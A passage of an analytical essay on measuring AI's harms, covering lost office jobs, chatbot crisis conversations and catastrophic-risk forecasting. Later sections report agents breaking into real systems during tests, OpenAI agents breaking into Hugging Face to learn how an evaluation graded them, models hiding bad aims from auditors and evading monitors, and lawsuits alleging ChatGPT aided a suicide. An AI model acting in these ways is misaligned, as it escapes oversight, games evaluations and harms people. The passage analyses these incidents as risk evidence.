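AI's effect on employment also includes the construction jobs. If the figure of 319,000 is right, AI has so far created more jobs on building sites than employers say it has eliminated through layoffs. But the new jobs do little for laid-off workers such as copywriters, and they end when the data centres are finished.

### How the trend decides the answer

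*Three Million Missing Jobs*, an earlier analysis by Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, estimated twice as many missing jobs. It extended the 2015–2019 growth trend of 1.9 per cent a year for employment in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services. By early 2026, employment in these sectors was 3 million jobs, or 8 per cent, below that trend. The later estimate covers a somewhat different group of jobs and uses a trend that starts in 2005, so it includes the recession of 2008–09.

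Keeping Levanon's group of jobs and changing only the growth rate separates the effect of the trend from the effect of the choice of jobs. His figures imply that the group had about 33.4 million jobs in December 2019 and 34.5 million in February 2026.

| Assumed growth per year | Jobs expected by February 2026 | Missing jobs | Employment in late 2022, compared with the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | 37.5 million | 3.0 million | On the trend |
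| 1.5% | 36.6 million | 2.1 million | 0.4 million above |
| 1.0% | 35.5 million | 1.0 million | 0.9 million above |
| 0.5% | 34.4 million | None | 1.4 million above |

Each half-point of growth changes the estimate by about a million jobs. Nobody knows which row is right, because nobody can observe how fast office employment would have grown without chatbots. Growth of 1.9 per cent may have been unusually fast, since all five years fell within a long economic expansion.

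The last column is relevant to the most common rival explanation, that employers hired too many people after the pandemic and have been correcting the mistake. Levanon rejects this because employment only just reached its old trend in late 2022. He adds that the information sector, the closest to "tech", accounts for less than a tenth of the gap. The second point shows that the shortfall is not confined to technology companies. The first depends on which growth rate is taken as the trend. If the sustainable rate was 1 per cent, firms had hired 900,000 people too many. Under that assumption, the estimated loss is smaller, and overhiring is another possible reason for it.

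Levanon also argues that the causes are not temporary, because the gap is widening when it should be narrowing. But a gap measured from a rising line widens whenever employment grows more slowly than the line. If white-collar employment stayed flat, this gap would grow by about 700,000 jobs a year, even if the original cause had ended long ago.

The timing makes it doubtful that AI started the decline. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), employment in these sectors peaked in November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month, so employers can hardly have reorganised around it by December. Higher interest rates are another possible cause, as the Federal Reserve had been raising them since March. But output kept growing while employment fell, which would be unexpected if higher rates had simply reduced demand. The sectors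 became more productive, and AI could be one reason, particularly in the later years.

Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) suggests that the pressure comes from a mixture of over-hiring, streamlined work and cost-cutting in anticipation of AI. Such cost-cutting would be an effect of AI even if the software never works as well as managers expect. A mixture seems the most likely explanation, but the trend line can't show how much each cause contributed.

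### Young workers in exposed occupations

Comparing groups of workers over the same period avoids extending an old trend. If interest rates or a weak economy affect two groups equally, the difference between them should show the effect of AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) makes this comparison using records from the payroll company ADP, which cover 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by exposure score.

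They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4 per cent after November 2022, compared with 6 per cent overall. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

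Almost half of that 19 per cent comes from growth in the comparison group. This is a problem if the two groups affect each other. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, but ten who would have joined the first group join the second instead. The groups become 90 and 110, a shortfall of 18 per cent although nobody is out of work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switched between exposure groups, but new graduates may be choosing different jobs from the start. Total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9 per cent, although every older age group grew. The 19 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how many young people AI has put out of work, though it may better measure how many are missing from the occupations they would have preferred.

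The gap arose through hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs were no more likely than before to leave or be fired, so a count of layoffs would miss nearly all of the gap.

According to Fortune (2026), critics suggested interest rates, over-hiring by technology firms, remote work and pandemic disruption as other causes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of them. The table shows how much more employment fell among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, after allowing for each factor.

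| Factor allowed for | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Working from home | 15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 |
| All three | 8 (not statistically significant) |

Interest rates seem to explain little. Construction is very sensitive to them and has low exposure to AI, so higher rates should have hurt the comparison group more. However, the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations also made little difference.

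Education is harder to interpret. If graduates' prospects worsened for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, then 9 points is the better estimate. But if AI harms graduates because it is good at what universities teach, controlling for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure. The data can't show which explanation is right.

The starting date matters too. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, when office workers could stay at home. Since that peak in mid-2020, young workers in the most exposed jobs have lost about 30 points relative to those in the least exposed. About 13 of those points cancelled the earlier gain, and the other 17 took them below their 2018–19 position. If this were only a return to normal, the decline should have stopped in late 2022, when the gain was gone, but it continued for more than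 three years after that.

Between 2022 and 2024, the employment gap for young workers was 13 points in the ADP payroll data but 2 points in the American Community Survey, where the margin of error includes zero. The two sources are close for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points, and differ mainly in education, health and public administration. The result therefore looks fairly solid for office work but not for the whole economy. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that estimates adjusted for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the method of calculation.

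Their best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people hand whole tasks to the chatbot Claude, and did not fall in the same way where people mostly work through tasks with it. Interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern.

Older workers can be harmed too. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman's finding that workers over 35 suffer most when they lose their jobs to AI, and that finding a new one takes about five weeks longer. The payroll study measures how many people have jobs, so it doesn't capture what happens to those who lose them.

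### Evidence from Denmark and Norway

An exposure score shows which jobs AI could affect, but not which workers use it. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations about their chatbot use and their employers' policies, then linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They found no clear difference between users and non-users in how earnings changed after ChatGPT appeared, and could rule out an average effect larger than 2 per cent. The same was true of people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day.

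Early-career jobs in exposed occupations declined in Denmark, much as they did in the United States, but the firms that had adopted AI did not drive the decline. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, also found no effect on early-career jobs. The Danish evidence is probably the best reason to doubt that AI explains most of the American gap, since it shows that exposed occupations can lose young workers for other reasons.

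The Danish comparison can also miss some of AI's effects on employment. A survey of workers excludes people who were never hired, so the evidence about them has to come from comparing workplaces. A firm that stops hiring because it expects to adopt AI next year would count as a non-adopter. A firm that uses AI well might also take customers from one that doesn't, and the drop in graduate hiring would then occur at the second firm. The records stop at the end of 2024, before AI agents could do much office work unsupervised.

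Hernæs and Kostøl used more recent data from Norway, covering all private-sector employment up to February 2026. They found that employment had grown by 0.1 per cent in the most exposed occupations since October 2022, compared with 0.3 per cent in the least exposed. Employment declined somewhat among young software developers, but young workers across the most exposed fifth of occupations showed no clear gap. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate decline.

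Hernæs and Kostøl also summarise research from Norway's neighbours. In Sweden, employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by 5.5 per cent in the most exposed quarter of occupations by the first half of 2025. Swedish researchers attribute part of the fall to higher interest rates. Finnish researchers found no effect.

Norwegians use AI a great deal, so low adoption can't explain the difference from the United States. Strong job protection might explain it by making firms slower to react, but protection mainly makes it harder to fire people, and the American decline came through hiring. A comparison of 39 countries also found that exposure to AI reduced job advertisements more where protection was stricter. Entry-level office hiring in the United States has clearly weakened, and AI has probably contributed. But the Nordic results make it hard to attribute all of the 19 per cent to AI, let alone all 1.5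 million missing jobs.

### Crisis conversations among chatbot users

The best-known figures on mental health describe how many chatbot users are in distress. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many users show signs of a crisis in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
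|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

With a billion users, the same percentages would give 700,000, 1.5 million and 1.5 million people, without any change in the risk to each user.

At this scale, wrongly flagging even one user in 2,000 would produce 400,000 false cases a week. The detection method would also miss anyone in crisis who doesn't mention it to a chatbot.

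Even a perfect count would not measure the harm ChatGPT causes, because many people were in crisis before they opened it. In a US government survey for 2023, about 1.4 per cent of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the previous year. If each of them was planning for between five and six weeks of the year and mentioned it to ChatGPT in each of those weeks, the weekly share would be about 0.15 per cent, the same as OpenAI's figure. This calculation is crude, since most ChatGPT users live outside the United States and most people don't tell a chatbot everything. But it shows that the figure is compatible with ChatGPT having no effect, and equally with ChatGPT making some people worse and helping others.

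Deaths raise the same problem. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, or about 9 per 100,000. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million ChatGPT users would die by suicide in a year, or roughly 1,400 a week, even if ChatGPT made no difference. Some of them will have talked to it in their last days. If chatbots raised or lowered the risk by 1 per cent, about 720 more or fewer of these users would die each year. Either change would be too small to distinguish from the effects of other things that influence suicide rates.

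### Lawsuits and controlled trials

Individual cases contain evidence that aggregate totals lack. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used it. Seven more lawsuits against the company followed in November, four of them over suicides.

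Transcripts can show that a chatbot responded dangerously, which may be enough to hold a company responsible and is certainly reason to change the product, but not what that person would have done without it. Lawsuits also don't show whether chatbots do more harm than good overall, because a family may sue over a death, but someone whom a chatbot persuaded to call a friend has no reason to sue.

Controlled trials provide the missing comparison, but so far only for small groups and short periods. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to a therapy chatbot or a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms had improved more in the chatbot group. The result does not carry over to ChatGPT, because the researchers designed their chatbot for treatment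 and monitored its conversations. The trial was also too small to reveal much about rare harms. If none of the 106 people who used the chatbot had suffered a particular harm, the true risk could still be almost 3 per cent.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied ordinary ChatGPT use among 981 participants. People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The trial randomly assigned only the type of chatbot and the subject of conversation, and participants chose how long to use it, so heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have used it more. Nobody was assigned to go without a chatbot, so the trial couldn't measure the overall effect of using one.

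### What would separate cause from coincidence

A company could learn much more by randomising the order in which users receive a change to the chatbot. It should not delay a fix that it knows will save lives, but it often doesn't know which of two versions is safer, and it rarely has to switch everybody on the same day. If users who got the new version first had fewer crises than those still waiting, the difference would be unlikely to be a coincidence.

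To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent change in an outcome that affects 0.15 per cent of users, researchers need about a million people in each group. To detect a 10 per cent change in suicides with the same probability, they would need to follow about 18 million people in each group for a year. No university could recruit that many, but OpenAI could fill both groups with less than 5 per cent of its users.

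Estimates of mental health harm should use outcomes measured outside chatbot conversations. If a chatbot responds coldly, people might stop confiding in it, and the share of conversations with signs of crisis would fall even though nobody was safer. OpenAI's own tests have a similar limit. An updated model gave the desired kind of response in 91 per cent of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 per cent, but better responses are only a proxy for fewer deaths.

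Hospital and death records would be a better measure if users let researchers link these records to their accounts. Denmark already has registers like those Humlum and Vestergaard linked to their surveys. Its population of about 6 million is too small for a study of suicides but might be large enough for a study of emergency psychiatric visits, which are much more common.

Such a trial would compare two versions of a chatbot. To measure the effect of having a chatbot at all, researchers could offer free subscriptions to a random selection of people who don't use one, then follow everyone, including those who decline the offer. This design would still measure only the effect on people who start using a chatbot because they were offered it free, and they may be quite different from people who turn to one because they have nobody else to talk to.

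## Catastrophic AI harm with no past cases to count

AI has not caused a global catastrophe, such as an AI-designed pandemic or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems, so forecasters don't have even a badly incomplete list of cases for checking their estimates. They also can't run the kind of experiment a company runs when it gives a new version of a chatbot to half its users and compares them with the rest, because such a catastrophe would happen once and affect everyone.

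Ecologists have always had some extinctions to count, and even the four extinct birds of eastern North America were enough to show that a forecast shouldn't include every bird species in the region. We have no past AI catastrophes to test forecasts against. Estimates of 2 per cent and 0.1 per cent for the annual risk differ by a factor of twenty, but both are roughly consistent with the absence of a catastrophe so far.

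### How much a quiet record shows

If the annual risk is p and stays the same, the probability of n years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)^n.

| Annual risk | Probability of 5 quiet years | Probability of 20 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.995 | 0.98 |
| 2% | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| 30% | 0.17 | 0.0008 |

Five years without a catastrophe are decent evidence against a risk of 30 per cent a year, but they barely help distinguish a risk of 2 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent. Someone who began with even odds between the two lower risks would now favour 0.1 per cent by 52 to 48. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 156 years without a catastrophe.

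The rule of three estimates the upper limit of a risk when no events have been observed. If n independent trials produce no events, the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk per trial, p, is about 3/n. The bound is the value of p at which n trials would have only a 5 per cent chance of producing no events, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so np is about 3 when p is small. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the true risk is probably below 1 in 1,000. By the usual statistical standard, five years without an event rule out only annual risks above 45 per cent. The rule of three would give 60 per cent, but it is inaccurate with so few trials.

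Counting AI tasks instead of years gives a much larger n but no more reassurance. Suppose AI agents have completed a billion tasks without a catastrophe. The rule limits the risk to 3 in a billion per task, but if agents complete another billion next year, that still allows for three catastrophes. In general, the limit on the expected number next year is

3 × (next year's tasks / all tasks so far)

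If use doubles every year, the number of tasks each year roughly equals the total from all earlier years. The limit then stays at three no matter how many years pass without a catastrophe.

Even this calculation assumes that the tasks are independent and equally risky. Copies of one model share the same flaws, so a million tasks may be closer to a single trial than to a million. New models can also do things that old ones couldn't, so their tasks may carry different risks. Suppose the annual risk starts at 0.1 per cent and doubles every year as systems improve. The probability of five years without a catastrophe is then 0.97, higher than under a steady annual risk of 2 per cent. Yet the annual risk passes 50 per cent in the tenth year.

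### Would anyone be left to notice?

Some philosophers think the absence of a past human extinction is even weaker evidence about the risk. If everyone had died, nobody would be here to examine the record, so anyone who examines it will find no extinction, whether the risk was low or high. On this view, 0.995 and 0.90 should both be 1, and the years without an extinction provide no evidence about the risk. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom named this effect the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper mainly about natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

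The best-known objection is a story by the philosopher John Leslie. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss. The prisoner could dismiss this because he would not have been alive to notice any other outcome, but he would be foolish not to suspect that they meant to miss. People who were alive five years ago are in a similar position. They could have written down their chances of surviving under each estimate of the risk, so their survival is evidence about which estimate is right. The argument for a shadow is arguably stronger for the distant past, because nobody existed beforehand who could have made such a prediction.

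A second objection is that most catastrophes would leave witnesses. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people to record it, so its absence is ordinary evidence that such pandemics are rare. How much we can infer from this about total extinction depends on the danger. A pandemic that killed everyone would probably be the extreme end of a range that includes many smaller ones, so we can use the smaller ones to help estimate its likelihood. We may not be able to do the same for an AI takeover, because it might have no smaller version.

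For AI, it matters little who is right, because fully accepting the selection argument would only move the odds from 52-48 back to 50-50.

### Asking experts

Because the historical record offers so little evidence, researchers have asked experts to estimate the risk. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran around 2013, experts put the chance that advanced machine intelligence would be "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. Nobody can score the accuracy of that estimate because it doesn't specify when the outcome would occur.

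Forecasts with dates also disagree widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, some of them specialists and others "superforecasters" with excellent records on ordinary political and economic questions. After months of debate, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, the median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent.

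A badly worded survey question can also measure the wrong thing. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its later panel of experts, LEAP, what share of panellists would describe AI progress by the end of 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid. It first reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. A panellist quite certain of moderate progress might still expect 15 per cent of colleagues to call it rapid, and would then appear to give rapid progress a 15 per cent chance. The institute revised its report after criticism.

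### Scoring the forecasters

Organisers can't score forecasts for 2100 yet, but they can score short-term forecasts by the same people. The tournament included 38 questions with answers due by mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, specialists and superforecasters did about equally well overall, but not on AI. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group had assigned to the scores that AI models achieved.

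| Benchmark | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more. The specialists did roughly two or three times better, not the 17 times that multiplying the three rows would give. Multiplying treats the benchmarks as separate tests, but they should count as a single surprise because language models improved at all three for much the same reasons.

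Earlier contests had the same result. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised forecasts of the best scores on two of these benchmarks a year ahead. The median forecast for MATH was about 13 per cent, and the best model scored 50. On MMLU, forecasters expected 57 per cent and the best model got 67.5. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters guessed too low again in the follow-up contest for 2023 and that experts did even worse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports instead that superforecasters missed by the widest margins, while Steinhardt himself and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus came closest, so the people counted as experts evidently differ widely in skill.

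Forecasts of harm have a much thinner record, with mistakes in both directions. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe a more recent mistake in the opposite direction in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, where they concede that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. Nobody had published a probability that others could score in either case, so it is hard to say how wrong either forecast was.

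The obvious next step is to give more weight to the long-run forecasts of people who predict best in the short run. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends forecasting contests on milestones 6 to 24 months away partly for this purpose, and LEAP plans something similar. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60 per cent of a set of hard programming problems by 2030, well above the median forecast. The institute wants to know what else these superforecasters believe if they turn out to be right.

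Testing forecasters on how well they predict benchmark scores would be useful, but it would cover only one part of a catastrophe forecast. Someone who predicts these scores accurately understands how fast capabilities grow, but may not be good at predicting whether a capable model would try to do harm or whether anyone could stop it.

### Risk models

An explicit risk model divides a catastrophe into steps so that people can argue about each one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this for misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend. Three of its eight main claims are that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would still be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

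A simplified version with invented numbers shows how such an argument works, and how it can go wrong.

| Step | Current model | More capable model, other steps unchanged | More capable model, other steps affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe misalignment that testers missed | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Model can act on it covertly | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Safeguards fail | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Risk of catastrophe | 0.15% | 1.4% | 5.4% |

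As in the earlier cyberattack example, greater capability alone makes the risk nine times as high. But a model that is good at acting covertly is probably also good at hiding bad aims from testers and getting past monitors. In the last column, one improvement therefore raises all three numbers and makes the risk 36 times as high.

Researchers can test some of the steps. For the first, they can deliberately train a model to have a bad aim and see whether auditors who don't know the aim can find it. Anthropic published such an exercise in 2025. Three of four teams found the hidden aim, and the fourth had no access to the model's internals or training data. These exercises are the closest equivalent to the known losses that ecologists use, because somebody knows the right answer. But a planted aim may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

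The claim that the list of dangers is complete is much harder to test. Anthropic states it separately, which is more candid than leaving it unstated. Anthropic also lists ways the argument could fail. One is that relevant abilities or tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents, has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"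 and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

METR had come to similar conclusions before, and each time the argument from limited capabilities had a little less room.

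| Date of METR's work | Subject | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Low risk, partly because of limited capabilities |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 automating research | Very low risk, but Anthropic's evidence was inadequate |
| June 2026 | What Claude Mythos 5 can do | METR's tasks could not set an upper limit |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in models up to July | Probably low risk, mainly because of limited capabilities |
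| November 2026 | Models up to July automating research | Low risk, but they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold |

The first row comes from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and the last from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's own rating for misalignment also changed, from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

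In the May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the company's evidence alone. It agreed partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any major field. This is also evidence from silence, but much better, because many people were using Opus 4.6 and anyone who had automated a field of research with it would have had good reason to say so. If there was only a 5 per cent chance of hearing nothing from users of a model that could do this, the lack of reports favours the conclusion that Opus 4.6 can't by almost twenty to one. Years without a catastrophe, by contrast, are weak evidence about the risk, because they would be likely even if the risk were worrying.

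### Why this reassurance expires

A model that can't carry out a long plan without blundering is not much of a threat, whatever its aims. This is a good argument about a model with that limitation, but the next model may not share it, and the argument gives us no evidence about that model's aims.

It also depends on having tests that the model fails. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the model did too well for the tasks to show its limits. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it made poor choices in a more open-ended task. That judgement is reasonable, but a test with a clear failing score would have been stronger evidence. Testers can write harder tasks, but they have to do so faster than models improve.

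Progress can also be abrupt. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, models went from 0 per cent in 2020 to 5 per cent in 2024, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that many people expected further progress to take years. In December 2024 a new OpenAI model, o3, scored above 75 per cent. If a company had relied on the 5 per cent score for reassurance, that score would have been out of date within months.

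Reviews take months too. Anthropic's August report covered models up to 15 July, and METR's misalignment review came out on 20 October, so its conclusion was about models that were at least 97 days old.

As models improve, a verdict of "low risk" will have to depend more on safeguards and on evidence about the models' aims, the two grounds that Jurkovic and colleagues trusted less. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone can yet measure models' aims. She writes that there are no settled methods and that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or just better at alignment tests. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

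Outsiders also can't check much of what reviewers see. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't see most of the reasons for them.

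### Near misses

Nuclear engineers faced a version of this problem decades ago. Serious reactor accidents are too rare to count, so US regulators study smaller failures that could have led to one and estimate how close each came. The sum is

annual risk = precursors per year × chance that a precursor becomes a catastrophe

If there are ten precursors a year and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe, the annual risk is about 1 per cent. For reactors, engineers can calculate the chance for each precursor fairly well because they know which pumps and valves still worked. For AI, people can count precursors, but any figure for the chance that one leads to a catastrophe is mostly guesswork.

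Even incidents that have already happened are difficult to count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, and staff noticed the fourth case only in August, while gathering material for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases, but no others as serious.

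The second search is reassuring, but not as much as its size suggests. A scan that caught only half of all such cases would still have a one in sixteen chance of finding all four known ones. The search also began by looking for signs of internet access, so it would tend to miss other kinds of trouble. The four cases are closer to one precursor than to four, because they all happened in tests built by the same outside partner.

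People who agree about the facts of AI incidents draw opposite conclusions. In the most prominent case, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Many AI safety researchers expect agents to get better at hiding such behaviour, making later incidents harder to catch and more damaging. Kapoor and Narayanan think the case supports what they call the continuity hypothesis, because the agents were clumsy enough to be noticed while they were still far from causing serious harm. But we would expect to notice only the clumsy agents, even if others were hiding successfully. OpenAI took about two months to discover its agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal, which is at least weak evidence against the idea that misbehaviour quickly becomes obvious.

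### Acting before the harm is visible

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, including nominees from over 30 countries, says governments face an "evidence dilemma", which One Giant Leap summarises in its newsletter article *The AI evidence dilemma*. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks comes in slowly. A government that waits for firm evidence may act too late to prevent serious harm, while one that acts early may impose rules that are costly, aimed at the wrong danger, and hard to repeal.

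Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists who are writing a book on AI as a "normal technology", think there is more time than this implies. New inventions usually take decades to change society because organisations have to find uses for them, retrain people and rewrite rules. In his lecture slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the same of AI. On catastrophic risks, he writes that "we have work to do but we're on track", and he recommends making society more resilient and spreading the technology more widely. If AI spreads slowly, people can observe small failures and fix their causes before they lead to large-scale harm.

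This disagreement is at least as much about whether a warning would come in time as about how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose the annual risk is 2 per cent and a government could prevent the catastrophe entirely if it acted in time. Waiting a year for a clear warning adds 0.2 percentage points of risk if the warning would come early enough nine times out of ten, but 1.8 points if it would do so only one time in ten. Two people who agree on the 2 per cent could therefore reasonably disagree about whether to wait.

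Slow diffusion also protects people only from harm that comes through widespread use. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, before any customer was involved, so slow adoption by banks and hospitals would not have prevented it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. They now consider cyberattacks an urgent danger, partly because agents can carry them out without human help, and they want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. They would still rather prepare for specific dangers than treat every rogue agent as a potential catastrophe. In practice, their position is closer to that of people who want to act early than the phrase "normal technology" suggests.

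The clearest evidence against the continuity hypothesis would be severe harm from AI with no smaller incident of the same kind beforehand. Discovering that capable agents had long been hiding serious misbehaviour would also count against it. If warnings came as predicted but companies ignored them, the hypothesis would be true but of little use. The evidence so far on how companies respond is mildly encouraging. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed part of their training to improve safety after the incidents. But these are the companies' own accounts, and Kapoor and Narayanan say it remains to be seen whether the public reaction will change how companies behave.

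It is harder to say what would count against acting early, since a few more years without a catastrophe hardly would. The evidence dilemma only describes a choice, but people who use it to argue for early action usually also predict that evidence will arrive too late. They would have to reconsider if researchers kept identifying dangers well before they became serious and governments kept responding in time. They should also worry less if agents grew much more capable while break-ins and deceptions became rarer per task, provided that independent searches were good enough to find them. The case for early rules would also weaken if the rules proved expensive and had no measurable effect on the precursors they were supposed to prevent. Anyone proposing such rules could say beforehand which incidents should become less common, and by when.

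### A catastrophe is not a debt

Ecologists can measure the habitat loss that creates an extinction debt, such as the area of forest cleared, even though they disagree about how many species will die out as a result and how soon. Someone who claims that an AI catastrophe is already on its way but not yet visible has no equivalent damage to measure, so the comparison with extinction debt fails.

There may be no AI catastrophe on the way. A bird species with too little habitat will die out unless people restore some of it, whereas the risk from AI in five years depends largely on models that companies have not trained and rules that governments have not passed. A few AI risks do resemble extinction debt, such as hidden ways back into compromised firewalls, or model weights (the numbers that make a model work), which developers can't recall once people have downloaded them. People can and should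 count these cases, but they are a small part of what worries forecasters, and most of the rest depends on decisions that the forecasts might change.
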